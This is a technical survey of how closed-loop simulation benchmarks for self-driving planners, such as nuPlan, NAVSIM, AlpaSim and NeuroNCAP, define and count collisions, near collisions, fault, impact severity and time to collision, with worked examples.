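# Dangerous driving events as a safety measure in closed-loop tests of self-driving planners

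## Closed-loop tests and the events they count

Some programs in a self-driving car turn camera images and laser scans into a picture of the surroundings. Another program, the planner, uses that picture or the images themselves to choose the car's path and speed over the next few seconds. Researchers test planners mostly in simulators, where crashes hurt nobody and the same drive can be repeated. They often report a planner's safety as a count of dangerous events: collisions, near collisions, leaving the road, driving the wrong way, and accelerating, braking or jolting beyond a set limit.

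Planners vary widely in design. PDM-Closed, which won the closed-loop part of a 2023 competition, applies fixed rules to a map and a list of nearby objects. According to *LLM-ASSIST* (Sharan, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2024), at each step it generates fifteen candidate paths from five target speeds and three sideways positions in the lane. It tests each path in its own small simulation, where all other road users keep a constant speed, and picks the one with the highest score. Other planners start from camera images. The planner in *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), built for a 2026 competition, uses images from five cameras and ranks 8,192 preset paths before picking one.

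### One drive, step by step

In a closed-loop test, the planner's actions change the situation it faces next. The simulated car that the planner drives is the ego vehicle, and one short simulated drive, usually rebuilt from a recorded one, is a scenario. In nuPlan, a benchmark that Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, built from 1,282 hours of driving in four cities, a scenario runs in steps of a tenth of a second. Each step goes like this:

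1. The simulator gives the planner the present scene: the map, the traffic lights, the ego vehicle's own motion and the positions of everyone nearby. A camera-based simulator renders new images from wherever the ego vehicle now is.
2. The planner returns a path, in the form of future positions with times attached. Lim and colleagues' planner returns forty of them, a tenth of a second apart, which makes four seconds of driving.
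3. A controller, the tracker, steers and brakes a simple physical model of a car so that it follows the path as closely as it can. nuPlan accepts paths that no real car could drive, and the tracker is there partly to stop users from cheating with them.
4. The other road users move on by a tenth of a second.
5. The planner receives the new scene and plans afresh, so the car drives only the first tenth of a second of each plan.

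After 150 rounds, or fifteen seconds, the scenario ends and the benchmark checks the path the ego vehicle actually took. A rollout is one such run of one planner. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) expresses the ego vehicle's part of the loop as *s*(*t*+1) = *C*(π(*m*, *x*)). The planner π turns the map *m* and every road user's recent movements *x* into a path, and the controller *C* turns the path into the ego vehicle's next state. That state then becomes part of *x*, which closes the loop.

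### Open-loop tests, and a benchmark in between

An open-loop test scores a planned path without requiring the planner to respond to the results of following it. Usually, the ego vehicle follows the recorded drive regardless of what the planner proposes, and the score depends on how far each proposed path is from the human driver's path.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners in opposite order. Karnchanachari and colleagues tested UrbanDriver, a neural network that imitates human drivers, and a much simpler planner that follows the middle of the lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. UrbanDriver scored 0.90 out of 1 in open loop and 0.68 in closed loop, while the simpler planner scored 0.30 and 0.73. The researchers attribute the reversal to closed-loop drives that develop into situations absent from the network's training. Some of it must also come from the difference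 in scoring, since nuPlan's open-loop score measures closeness to the human path and its closed-loop score measures rule-following and progress. Still, the problem is common enough to have a name, the "OL-CL gap", and *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is devoted to it.

NAVSIM, a popular benchmark for camera-based planners, falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. It asks the planner for a single four-second path. A tracker then drives that path in steps of a tenth of a second while the other road users follow their recorded movements. *BLUE* (2026) explains that the planner is not queried again. Researchers disagree on what to call this. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) class NAVSIM as open-loop, Peng and colleagues class it as closed-loop, and *FPD-Drive* (2026) and *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) both call it "pseudo-closed-loop". "Partly closed-loop" seems fair,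 because the tracker and the car's physics affect the result, but a planner that drifts off its line never has to recover. NAVSIM's second version adds a stage that starts from shifted positions, headings and speeds, with images rendered in advance. According to *SimWAM* (2026), the traffic in this stage reacts to the ego vehicle.

The distinction matters in practice. Gao and colleagues compared NAVSIM scores with scores in AlpaSim, a fully closed-loop simulator. A planner named DrivoR reached 93.7 out of 100 on NAVSIM and 0.349 out of 1 in AlpaSim; their own planner, Lao Siji, reached 88.5 and 0.907. Lao Siji had trained in AlpaSim, though on other scenes, and DrivoR had not, so some of this is familiarity with the simulator. But openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model with no AlpaSim training either, had the lowest NAVSIM score in the comparison (82.0) and still came out slightly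 ahead of DrivoR in AlpaSim, at 0.377. (It did have the help of Gao and colleagues' own speed control.)

### Who else is on the road

Log replay is the simplest way to fill a simulated road with traffic. The other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. This is realistic as long as the ego vehicle drives as the original car did. If it brakes where the human driver did not, the car behind may drive straight through it. If it tries to merge where the human driver did not, a car that would have made room on a real road will not do so.

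Reactive traffic responds to the ego vehicle. In nuPlan, each simulated car follows the centre of its lane and sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula based on the driver's desired speed and the gap to whatever is ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists still move as recorded in the log, because their behaviour is hard to model. Karnchanachari and colleagues found that reactive cars reduced the number of false collisions, but warned that a planner built on the same formula as the traffic may have an unfair advantage.

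Reactive traffic is not necessarily realistic. Peng and colleagues replayed human drivers' recorded drives in nuPlan and let the surrounding traffic react. The drives scored 75.86 out of 100 with IDM traffic and 94.25 with traffic controlled by a neural network trained on recordings. The human path was the same both times and could not respond to other cars, so the difference comes from the simulated traffic.

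The choice of traffic affects some planners more than others. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) reports that PDM-Closed's nuPlan score falls from 92.84 to 92.13 when reactive traffic replaces log replay, while the score of a version of the planner Plan-R1 trained by imitation falls from 85.48 to 81.01.

### The benchmarks

| Benchmark | Simulator | Source of scenarios | Traffic | Length of a drive | Score |
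|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Its own: map and objects, no rendered images | Recorded drives in four cities | Log replay or reactive | 15 seconds | Closed-Loop Score (CLS) |
| CARLA Leaderboard | CARLA, a 3D graphics world | Designed routes | Reactive | A whole route | Driving Score |
| Bench2Drive | CARLA | Short designed routes, one difficult situation each | Scripted | A short route | Driving Score |
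| NAVSIM | Simplified view from above | nuPlan recordings | Log replay; reactive in part of version 2 | 4 seconds, one plan | PDM Score (PDMS), extended in version 2 (EPDMS) |
| NeuroNCAP | Scenes rebuilt from camera recordings | Recorded drives with an added vehicle on a collision course | Scripted | A few seconds | NeuroNCAP score |
| HUGSIM | Scenes rebuilt from camera recordings | 436 scenarios from recorded drives | Reactive | Up to the length of the recording | HD-Score |
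| AlpaSim challenge, Physical AI track | AlpaSim: scenes rebuilt from recordings | Recorded clips from nine countries | Log replay | About 20 seconds | Policy Capability Score |

CARLA is the only simulator in the table whose world is not based on recorded drives. Its planners receive a route and must reach the end of it. The official CARLA challenge uses ten routes and runs each one five times in each of two kinds of weather. The CARLA RAI Challenge's *RAI Leaderboard* defines the Driving Score as the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with each infraction.

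Simulators that rebuild scenes from recordings can show a camera-based planner views from places the original car never went. HUGSIM grades its scenarios from easy to extreme, and *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) describes HUGSIM's HD-Score as route completion weighted by safety and comfort at every step. In NeuroNCAP, which was inspired by the European crash-test programme, another vehicle is about to hit the ego vehicle. The planner earns full marks for avoiding the crash and partial marks for reducing the impact speed.

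NVIDIA, the research group KE:SAI and the University of Hong Kong organised a large public contest using AlpaSim in 2026. A drive on its Physical AI track scores zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far sideways from its route. Otherwise it earns marks for progress. The organisers had to correct these checks while the contest was running. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) lists drives that wrongly failed the sideways check, an error that led the organisers to re-score all official results in October. Earlier in the contest, the nuPlan track had run without an off-road check.

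### Why researchers count events

The number of crashes is the obvious measure of safety, but tests of this size contain few. A standard nuPlan test set has 1,114 fifteen-second scenarios, or about 4.6 hours of driving. Judging by Sharan and colleagues' figures, PDM-Closed caused a collision in roughly 2% of them, or about twenty scenarios. Two good planners would differ by only a few collisions. Near collisions and harsh movements are more common. PDM-Closed came too close to a collision in about 7% of scenarios and broke a limit on its motion in about 5%. Counting these events provides more data for comparing planners' safety, provided that the events are related to crashes, which has to be tested empirically.

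Distance from the human driver's path is a poor guide to safety, although it is always available and needs no crashes. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives an example in which a human drives along a road at 100 km/h. One planner stays in the lane but slows to 70 km/h. It falls another 8.3 metres behind the human every second, and its average distance from the human's position over a four-second plan is 18.75 metres. Another planner keeps its speed but swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the road. Its average distance is 0.90 metres, so it scores about twenty times better than the planner that stayed in the lane.

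Benchmarks therefore check for particular things going wrong, of five main kinds:

- A collision: the ego vehicle touches another road user or an object. Most benchmarks count only at-fault collisions, those that their rules attribute to the ego vehicle.
- A near collision: nothing touches, but contact would follow very soon if both parties kept their present speed and heading. The time left until then is the time to collision (TTC).
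- A road departure: part of the ego vehicle leaves the drivable area, the part of the map on which the benchmark lets it drive.
- Wrong-way movement: the ego vehicle travels against the direction of its lane.
- An exceeded motion limit: the ego vehicle speeds up, brakes or turns too hard, or its acceleration changes too abruptly. The rate of that change is jerk.

Sharan and colleagues call all five "dangerous driving events". They count one event for any scenario in which at least one of the five happens, so a drive in which the car brakes too hard, leaves the road and hits a cyclist counts the same as a drive in which it only brakes too hard. Their system, LLM-Assist, lets a large language model adjust the settings of PDM-Closed whenever PDM-Closed predicts a poor score for its own plans. They reported that it reduced dangerous driving events in nuPlan by 11%.

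### The parts of an event definition

Each of these events is defined by a measured quantity, a threshold, and a rule for how long or how often the quantity must cross the threshold before the benchmark counts an event. In symbols, an event occurs if *q*(*t*) > θ in at least *k* steps of the drive, where *q* is the quantity and θ is the threshold. For time to collision, the condition is *q*(*t*) < θ because small values are dangerous.

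In a made-up drive, the ego vehicle's front corner is outside the drivable area by 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.4 and 0 metres over eight steps. With nuPlan's threshold of 0.3 metres, the corner is too far out in three steps. Those steps form two separate excursions in one drive, so the count is three, two or one depending on whether steps, excursions or drives are counted. If an excursion has to last at least two steps, only the first qualifies. With a threshold of 0.5 metres, the count is zero.

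Benchmarks differ in how they count repeated or prolonged violations. In nuPlan, a drive fails if the vehicle is too far off the road at a single time step, and further excursions make no difference. CARLA penalises each infraction separately. HUGSIM scores every time step, so a long violation lowers the score more than a short one. The rules also vary by event within nuPlan. It counts a collision once, however long the contact lasts, and then leaves the other party out of later checks. Its wrong-way measure includes duration, because it is the distance the ego vehicle travels against traffic within one second.

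Planner B may have fewer dangerous events than planner A on the same benchmark because it drives more safely. It may also have stayed just inside a threshold that A narrowly crossed, met traffic that suited it, been lucky in a few drives out of a thousand, or driven less. In Gao and colleagues' comparison of seven planners on HUGSIM, openpilot scored highest both for avoiding collisions (0.819) and for time to collision (0.792). However, it completed only 22% of its routes because it often stopped and didn't start again, so they left it out of their ranking.

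## Collisions: contact, fault and severity

Collisions are the most serious events that benchmarks count. Published definitions differ on how close two vehicles must come for a collision to be recorded, which collisions count against the ego vehicle, and whether a light touch matters as much as a crash at speed.

### When two vehicles touch

Most simulators represent each road user by its bounding box, a rectangle seen from above. A collision occurs at step *t* when the ego vehicle's box touches or overlaps another box, so the shortest distance between them, *d*(*t*), is 0.

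An earlier paper, *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), defined collisions more broadly. It counted one whenever the simulated car came within 5 cm of another road user, a fixed obstacle or the edge of the road. Under this rule, a car that passes a parked van with 4 cm to spare has collided with it. Brushing the kerb also counts as a collision, whereas nuPlan checks the road edge separately.

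SafetyNet checks each path from a neural network against a set of rules and replaces any path that fails. In simulation it cut collisions by 95%, from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles. The published figures do not separate collisions with road users from those with obstacles and road edges. Leaving the road was among the main reasons SafetyNet rejected the network's paths, so fewer collisions with road edges may explain a good part of the drop.

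A margin of 5 cm is also smaller than many of the errors in the recordings. nuPlan's boxes come from an automatic labelling system, which Karnchanachari and colleagues compared with boxes drawn by people. They measured agreement as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For vehicles, the system's accuracy score (F1, which combines missed vehicles and false detections) was 87.5 out of 100 when the required agreement was 0.7, but only 33.4 when it was 0.9. For a car 1.9 metres wide, an agreement of 0.9 corresponds to a sideways error of 10 cm. Errors at least that large are therefore common, so a simulated overlap of a few centimetres could be a near miss on the real road, and vice versa.

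Simulators also check for contact only at fixed intervals, often ten times a second. Two cars approaching each other at a combined 30 m/s move three metres closer between checks, so the checks can miss a brief contact between their corners.

Studies can also choose whether to count every contact or at most one collision per scene. Vitelli and colleagues recorded at most one collision per 25-second scene and divided the total by the miles driven. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026), which used AlpaSim to test smaller versions of a large driving model, also counted several collisions in one rollout as one. The choice can considerably change the reported reduction in collisions. Suppose planner A hits one thing in each of ten scenes and four things in each of five others, while planner B has the same ten single contacts but no collisions in the other five scenes.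 Collisions fall from 30 to 10, or 67%, if every contact counts, but from 15 to 10, or 33%, if each scene counts at most once.

### Whose fault it is

Most benchmarks leave out some collisions because, under log replay, the car behind cannot brake for the ego vehicle. Suppose the human driver went through a scene at 14 m/s with another car 10 metres behind, and the planner drives at 12 m/s. The replayed car closes the gap at 2 m/s and hits the ego vehicle after five seconds. Counting such collisions would make any planner more cautious than the recorded human look dangerous.

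nuPlan's rules, as Karnchanachari and colleagues describe them, depend on where the other party was and on what the ego vehicle was doing:

1. If the other party was stationary, the ego vehicle is at fault.
2. If the other party was in front of the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle is at fault.
3. If the other party was in an adjacent lane, the ego vehicle is at fault only if it was changing lanes.
4. If the other party hit the ego vehicle from behind, the ego vehicle is not at fault.
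5. If the ego vehicle was standing still when the other party hit it, it is not at fault.

nuPlan then considers what the ego vehicle hit. One at-fault collision with a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian brings the score for the drive to zero. One with a cone, barrier or similar object only halves it, though a second such collision also brings it to zero.

AlpaSim uses a simpler rule. According to *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (Cho, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a collision is at fault if the impact is on the front or side of the ego vehicle, and scoring stops at the first collision of any kind. Rear impacts therefore end a drive without counting as failures. The paper's open-loop tests count any overlap between the planned path and another road user's recorded path, regardless of fault, so its open-loop and closed-loop collision rates measure different things.

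Some evidence supports including front impacts in these rules. When Gao and colleagues removed the part of their planner that limits its speed according to the car ahead, at-fault front collisions rose from 15 to 76 in 433 AlpaSim scenes, while side contacts and unclassified failures together rose from about 4 to 8. Front impacts evidently depend heavily on how the ego vehicle controls its speed.

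Side impacts are harder to judge. If another car drifts into the side of an ego vehicle that is keeping to its lane, AlpaSim counts the collision as the ego vehicle's fault, but nuPlan does not.

Fault rules probably do not remove every false collision. The 2023 nuPlan competition tested planners with both replayed and reactive traffic, and all four leading entries did slightly better on at-fault collisions when the traffic reacted. The average collision mark of one entry, AID, rose from 0.939 to 0.969 out of 1, which closed about half the gap to a perfect mark. The same fault rules applied in both tests, so the difference suggests that the rules count some collisions against the planner that more responsive traffic would have avoided.

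The rules can also exclude collisions that the planner causes. If a car brakes hard for no good reason, the car behind may hit it, and neither nuPlan nor AlpaSim counts that collision. A planner could therefore reduce its at-fault collisions by braking more often and more sharply, while causing more rear impacts.

### Emergency braking in 150 scenes

*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) describes a planner entered in the 2026 AlpaSim contest. The planner is built on a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text. It uses images from the front camera and makes a new plan every half second. In early tests it often ran into slower or stationary vehicles. In 64% of its front collisions, the last plan before the impact did not slow the car down.

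They therefore added a separate emergency brake. It finds road users in the camera image, picks the nearest one on the planned path, and estimates the distance to it, *d*, and the speed at which the gap is closing, *c*. It then calculates the room left for braking, *g*, and the deceleration needed, *a*:

*g* = *d* − 2.5 − 0.4*c*

*a* = *c*² / 2*g*

The 2.5 metres are a safety gap, and the 0.4 seconds allow for delay. The brake comes on if *a* exceeds 3 m/s² or if no room is left. At 10 m/s with a stationary car 25 metres ahead, *g* is 18.5 metres and *a* is 2.7 m/s², so the brake stays off. At 20 metres, *g* is 13.5 metres and *a* is 3.7 m/s², so the brake comes on.

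Hiratsuka and colleagues ran the planner twice through the same 150 scenes without the brake and twice with it. The percentages and the last two rows of this table are recalculated from their counts.

| Scenes out of 150 | First runs: no brake | First runs: brake | Change | Second runs: no brake | Second runs: brake | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | 35 | 12 | −66% | 33 | 10 | −70% |
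| Hit from behind | 15 | 25 | +67% | 15 | 23 | +53% |
| Either kind of collision | 50 | 37 | −26% | 48 | 33 | −31% |
| Either kind of collision, or left the road or the route corridor | 84 | 75 | −11% | 79 | 77 | −3% |

The counts can be added because no scene appears in more than one of them. Scoring stops at the first collision or departure, so each scene has exactly one outcome, and the outcomes in every run add up to 150.

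The brake cut at-fault collisions by about two thirds, but all collisions by only a quarter to a third. The last row of the table needs more caution, because a drive that no longer ends in a crash lasts longer and has more time to go wrong in another way. Road departures rose from 22 to 27 in the first runs and from 23 to 31 in the second. However, the car had braked hard in the three seconds before only 3 of the 27 departures in the first runs, and 19 of those 27 scenes had also ended off the road without the brake.

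Hiratsuka and colleagues also traced each scene from one outcome to the other. Of the 35 scenes with an at-fault collision in the first run without the brake:

- 11 ended with another vehicle hitting the ego vehicle from behind
- 9 still ended in an at-fault collision
- 9 earned full marks
- 2 ended without a collision or departure but with too little progress for full marks
- 2 ended off the road
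- 2 ended outside the route corridor

Of the 35 scenes, as many turned into rear impacts as ended without any collision or departure. Three scenes that had gone perfectly without the brake ended in an at-fault collision when the planner used it. Some of these changes are due to chance, since 38 of the 150 scenes scored differently when the planner without the brake ran a second time on different hardware.

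How much safer the brake made the car depends on whether real drivers behind it would have stopped in time. If all of them would have, the extra rear impacts are artifacts of log replay and the fairer figure for the first runs is 66%, but if none would have, it is 26%. The simulation cannot show whether they would have, because its following cars do not brake to avoid a collision.

There are reasons to doubt the higher figure. Hiratsuka and colleagues chose the brake's settings by replaying the detector on recorded drives. With those settings, the detector triggered at least a second before impact in 29 of 41 front collisions, but also in 19 of 62 drives that had no incident. Unnecessary braking that often could be a hazard to vehicles behind. The researchers also tuned the settings on the same 150 scenes, so they warn that the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

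They also acknowledge the danger of rear impacts, writing that "abrupt braking poses a genuine safety hazard in real-world traffic" and that the contest's scoring rewards the trade-off. Their figures imply that scenes with a rear impact kept about two thirds of their marks on average, while every scene with an at-fault collision scored zero. Entrants therefore have a reason to accept rear impacts to avoid front ones, whether or not this makes anyone safer.

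### How hard the impact is

A collision count gives a touch in a car park the same weight as a crash on a motorway. The twelve at-fault collisions that remained in Hiratsuka and colleagues' first run with the brake varied widely in severity. In one, the car braked from 9.2 m/s to 0.7 m/s, slower than walking pace, and still made contact. In another, it was travelling at 21.7 m/s (78 km/h) when it hit what seems to have been a stationary vehicle. In a third, it was travelling at 32 m/s, but the vehicle ahead was moving at about 27 m/s, so they collided at a relative speed of only about 5 m/s.

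The last case shows why severity has to depend on the relative speed of the two vehicles. NeuroNCAP's score works this way. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro NCAP*, give five stars to a planner that avoids the collision. Otherwise the score is

4 × max(0, 1 − *v*ᵢ / *v*ᵣ)

where *v*ᵢ is the relative speed at impact and *v*ᵣ is what it would have been if the planner had done nothing. Even the gentlest touch costs one star, and a crash at full speed costs all five.

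For the first two of those crashes, this formula would give 3.7 stars to the car that braked to 0.7 m/s and 0.4 stars to the one that hit at 21.7 m/s, using the speed three seconds before impact as the reference.

In Ljungbergh and colleagues' results, two planners each crashed in 68.7% of tests but scored 2.67 and 1.84. The better one, at 2.67, was a crude rule that drives straight ahead and brakes if it detects something in its path less than two seconds away. The other was UniAD, a well-known camera-based planner, with an added step that pushes its path away from obstacles.

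Much of the gap comes from their frontal tests, in which an oncoming vehicle has drifted into the ego vehicle's lane. The braking rule crashed every time but scored 1.85 stars, which means it had slowed by about 46% of the reference speed on average. UniAD avoided a crash in 7.6% of these tests, which earned it 0.38 of its 0.66 stars. The remaining 0.28 stars imply that when it crashed, it had slowed by only about 8% of the reference speed.

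Severity can also differ between versions of one system that have similar collision counts. Hiratsuka and colleagues tested a version of their brake that checks the camera five times a second instead of ten. It had 13 at-fault scenes, compared with 12 and 10 for the faster version, but the median speed of the ego vehicle in front collisions was 2.4 m/s instead of 9.1 m/s. The slower version had only twelve front collisions in its single run, so this difference in speed may be due to chance.

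Impact speed alone is an incomplete measure of harm, because a pedestrian may die at a speed that leaves a car's occupants unhurt. nuPlan's rules distinguish road users from objects but ignore speed. NeuroNCAP measures speed but contains no pedestrians, because its image renderer cannot handle bodies that change shape. A measure of expected injury would need both the impact speed and the type of road user or object hit.

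### Whether anyone could have avoided it

Fault rules are based on the geometry of the impact and don't account for whether a good driver could have prevented it. Tran, Riviere and colleagues address this in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* by putting a model of a careful human driver in the ego vehicle's place. A scenario is avoidable if the model driver gets through it without a collision, and unavoidable otherwise. A planner that crashes in an avoidable scenario has failed.

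The model comes from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose division of traffic into types of scenario also appears in a United Nations vehicle regulation. When another car cuts in, the model driver reacts in stages:

1. It notices the danger once the other car has moved 0.375 metres sideways.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to judge that it must brake.
3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to move its foot and apply the brakes.

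Tran and colleagues extended this approach to oncoming cars that make a U-turn or swerve around an obstacle. They tested Autoware, an open-source driving system that some public taxi and bus services use, and six learned planners. All seven showed weaknesses in scenarios that the model driver could handle. This is stronger evidence of a fault in the planner than a raw collision count, because the crashes can't be blamed on the other driver alone.

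Tran and colleagues call a scenario unavoidable when careful braking is not enough to prevent a crash. Their model driver never steers, so steering might still prevent the crash. Ljungbergh and colleagues designed NeuroNCAP's frontal tests so that braking can soften the crash but only steering can prevent it. One planner, VAD with the same added avoidance step as UniAD, avoided the crash in 26% of runs.

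Tran and colleagues criticise an earlier definition, which called a collision avoidable if the same planner could prevent it with different settings. That definition helps engineers tune one planner, but it doesn't work for comparing two, because the same crash might be avoidable for one and unavoidable for the other. It also counts a crash as unavoidable when the planner is so badly designed that no setting would prevent it.

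### Three hard cases

The ego vehicle is driving at 20 m/s when a car doing 12 m/s cuts in from the next lane at a sideways speed of 1.5 m/s. The model driver notices after 0.25 seconds and has the brakes on after 1.4 seconds, by which time the gap has shrunk by 11.2 metres. If the ego vehicle then brakes at 7 m/s², it needs another 4.6 metres to match the other car's speed, so it needs a gap of about 16 metres at the start to avoid a collision.

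With a gap of 20 metres, a collision is the planner's failure under every definition. With a gap of 10 metres, the cars touch after 1.25 seconds, before the model driver has started to brake. nuPlan and AlpaSim would still classify the ego vehicle as at fault, because it struck a car in front of it. If the other car had moved across a few tenths of a second later and hit the ego vehicle's side, the ego vehicle would count as at fault in AlpaSim but not in nuPlan.

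Log replay can create such cut-ins by itself. If the planner drives faster than the recorded human did, the ego vehicle may reach a gap that another car is about to enter. The gap was empty in the recording, so the replayed car moves into it anyway. The planner is partly at fault for putting the ego vehicle there, but a real driver in the other car would probably have looked and waited.

An ego vehicle may brake to a stop in a live lane on an open road because its camera has mistaken a parked car for an obstacle in its path. If the car behind hits it, neither nuPlan nor AlpaSim counts the collision against the ego vehicle, though the planner may lose marks for lack of progress. Reactive traffic does not help much, because a following car that always responds to the gap ahead will normally stop in time, and then the results don't show the danger at all.

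If the model driver's reaction times apply to the car behind, a benchmark could use them to separate rear impacts that are artefacts of replay from crashes that a careful human would have had too, instead of discarding them all. Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, and the one behind takes 1.15 seconds to start braking, then brakes at 7 m/s². If the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², the follower needs a gap of about 6 metres to avoid a collision. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the maximum for Hiratsuka and colleagues' emergency brake, the follower needs 19 metres. With a gap of 15 metres, which is one second at that speed, a rear impact is therefore an artefact if the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², but a careful human would also have crashed if it brakes at 8 m/s². The recordings contain the gaps and speeds needed for this calculation.

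Such a test would not show whether the braking was justified. Braking fully for a child in the road is right even if the car behind cannot stop, so a benchmark would also have to check whether the ego vehicle would have hit something if it had not braked.

If the ego vehicle brushes a cone while passing roadworks at 1 m/s, it is at fault because the cone was stationary. In nuPlan, this collision halves the drive's score. Brushing a second cone would reduce the score to zero, as would running over a cyclist. Crashing into a barrier at 60 km/h also only halves the score, because barriers and cones belong to the same category.

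It is not even certain that the car would have touched the cone. When Karnchanachari and colleagues checked their automatic labels, they accepted a cone as correctly placed if its box and the hand-drawn box shared at least 15% of their combined area. For a cone 40 cm wide, that allows a sideways error of about 30 cm.

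## Near collisions: time to collision and its alternatives

A car that stops a hand's width short of a lorry has not hit anything, so a collision count treats it like a car that never came near one. Benchmarks therefore often check for near collisions too. Most of them use time to collision (TTC), which J. C. Hayward proposed in 1972. For one car following another in the same lane,

TTC = *d* / *c*

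where *d* is the gap between the cars and *c* is the speed at which the gap is closing. If the gap is not closing, TTC is infinite.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and the car ahead at 8 m/s, with 8 metres between them. The gap closes at 7 m/s, so the time to collision (TTC) is 1.14 seconds. If the car ahead keeps its speed, the ego vehicle can avoid hitting it by braking at *c*²/2*d*, or about 3.1 m/s², where *c* is the closing speed and *d* is the gap. A TTC of 1.14 seconds passes nuPlan's test, which has a bound of 0.95 seconds, but counts as a close call under SafetyNet's bound of 1.5 seconds.

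TTC needs a more general definition for road users who are not in the same lane. The entry *Time To Collision (TTC)* in Criticality Metrics' online catalogue defines it as the shortest time until the predicted distance between two road users is zero. The result depends on the method used to predict their movements, which varies between benchmarks.

### How benchmarks calculate it

nuPlan's documentation describes this procedure, which the benchmark applies to every tenth of a second of the finished drive:

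1. Select the road users to check. Those in front of the ego vehicle and those crossing its path always count. Those alongside count only if the ego vehicle is not fully inside one lane, or is in an intersection.
2. Move the ego vehicle's bounding box and the others forward in straight lines at their present speeds, a tenth of a second at a time, for up to three seconds.
3. Take the first time at which the ego vehicle's box overlaps another as the TTC. If no boxes overlap within three seconds, TTC is infinite.
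4. Fail the drive on this check if the smallest TTC at any point is not above 0.95 seconds.

The projection moves in steps of 0.1 seconds, so TTC can be 0.9 or 1.0 seconds but nothing in between. If contact would occur at 0.93 seconds, the boxes first overlap at the 1.0-second step and the drive passes. In practice, a drive fails the TTC check only if the boxes overlap at the 0.9-second step or earlier.

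That is a short time for a human driver. The careful driver in Tran and colleagues' model takes 1.15 seconds to judge a danger and apply the brakes. In the example with the 8-metre gap, a driver who noticed the slower car only at that moment would hit it just before starting to brake.

The check is stricter over a whole drive than at a single moment. If the ego vehicle in the example brakes at 3.1 m/s², it barely avoids contact, and TTC falls towards zero as the gap closes. To keep TTC above 0.95 seconds throughout, it must brake at about 3.9 m/s², which leaves a final gap of 1.8 metres.

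A car closing in from behind does not count at all, just as a rear impact does not count as the ego vehicle's fault.

*NAVSIM* (2024) describes a similar test, in which the planner loses its TTC mark if the ego vehicle's TTC falls below a threshold at any step of the four-second drive. *iPad* (2025) gives the threshold as one second. The Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS Metrics*, which adapts NAVSIM's rules for the Autoware driving system, projects the ego vehicle 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 seconds ahead and compares these projections with other road users' recorded positions at those times. nuPlan instead assumes that other road users keep their present speed and heading.

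The difference matters when the car ahead is about to brake. Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 3 metres apart, and the recorded car ahead then brakes at 8 m/s². After 0.9 seconds it is 3.2 metres behind where constant speed would have put it, so Autoware's version finds an overlap and fails the planner immediately. In nuPlan, TTC is infinite when the braking starts and drops below the bound about a third of a second later, once the car ahead has slowed enough.

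HUGSIM's collision and TTC checks also cover scenery, including buildings, fences and vegetation (*Latent-WAM*, 2026). Straight-line projection can cause false alarms here. A car taking a bend of 50 metres' radius at 10 m/s may be on a safe path, but after one second the projection puts it about a metre outside that path. If a fence is closer than that, the test records a near collision.

The scoring rules for the Physical AI track of the 2026 AlpaSim contest do not count near collisions, so a drive loses no marks for passing close to other cars.

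Benchmarks also differ in what they count. nuPlan records at most one failure per drive. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), which tests simulated traffic rather than planners, counts every vehicle whose TTC with the ego vehicle becomes risky, so one drive can add several to the total.

### SafetyNet's close calls

Vitelli and colleagues defined near collisions more broadly when they tested SafetyNet. A 25-second scene contained a close call if there was no collision but the ego vehicle did at least one of the following:

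- came within 25 cm of another road user
- had a TTC below 1.5 seconds
- followed another road user by less than one second

SafetyNet's rule-based checks reduced close calls by 40%, from 74.5 to 45.0 per 1,000 miles, and collisions by 95%. The two percentages are hard to compare because a scene with a collision cannot also count as a close call, so every crash that the checks turn into a near miss adds one to the close calls. The sum of the two counts fell by 70%, from 166.0 to 49.6 scenes per 1,000 miles.

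The improvement is less impressive for two reasons. First, SafetyNet rejects a planned path if the distance, TTC or headway along it is too small, so the test partly measures what the system directly controls. Second, scenes in which the car fell behind the recorded human driver and was more than 5 m/s slower rose from 213.9 to 277.0 per 1,000 miles, and slower cars come close to others less often.

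### What TTC leaves out

Time to collision (TTC) is calculated as if neither vehicle will change speed or direction. Suppose the ego vehicle is 4 metres behind another car and both are travelling at 15 m/s. TTC is infinite, although the ego vehicle will reach the other car's present position in 0.27 seconds and would have almost no time to respond if that car braked.

Researchers have developed many other measures for such cases. Wang, Popp and Winner (2022), in *Acceleration-Based Collision Criticality Metric for Holistic Online Safety Assessment in Automated Driving*, give formulas for most of the common ones:

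- **Time headway** is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's own speed. It identifies tailgating even when the gap is constant.
- **Required deceleration** is how hard the ego vehicle must brake to avoid contact, *c*²/2*d* if the car ahead keeps its speed. Dividing it by the hardest braking the car can manage gives the brake threat number. Above 1, braking alone can't prevent the crash.
- **Post-encroachment time** suits crossing paths. It is the time between one road user leaving the area where the paths cross and the other entering it. One can calculate it only afterwards, though a predictive version exists.
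- **Stopping-distance margin** imagines that the car ahead brakes to a halt. It is the gap plus that car's braking distance, minus the distance the ego vehicle needs to react and stop. If it is negative, the ego vehicle would hit the other car.

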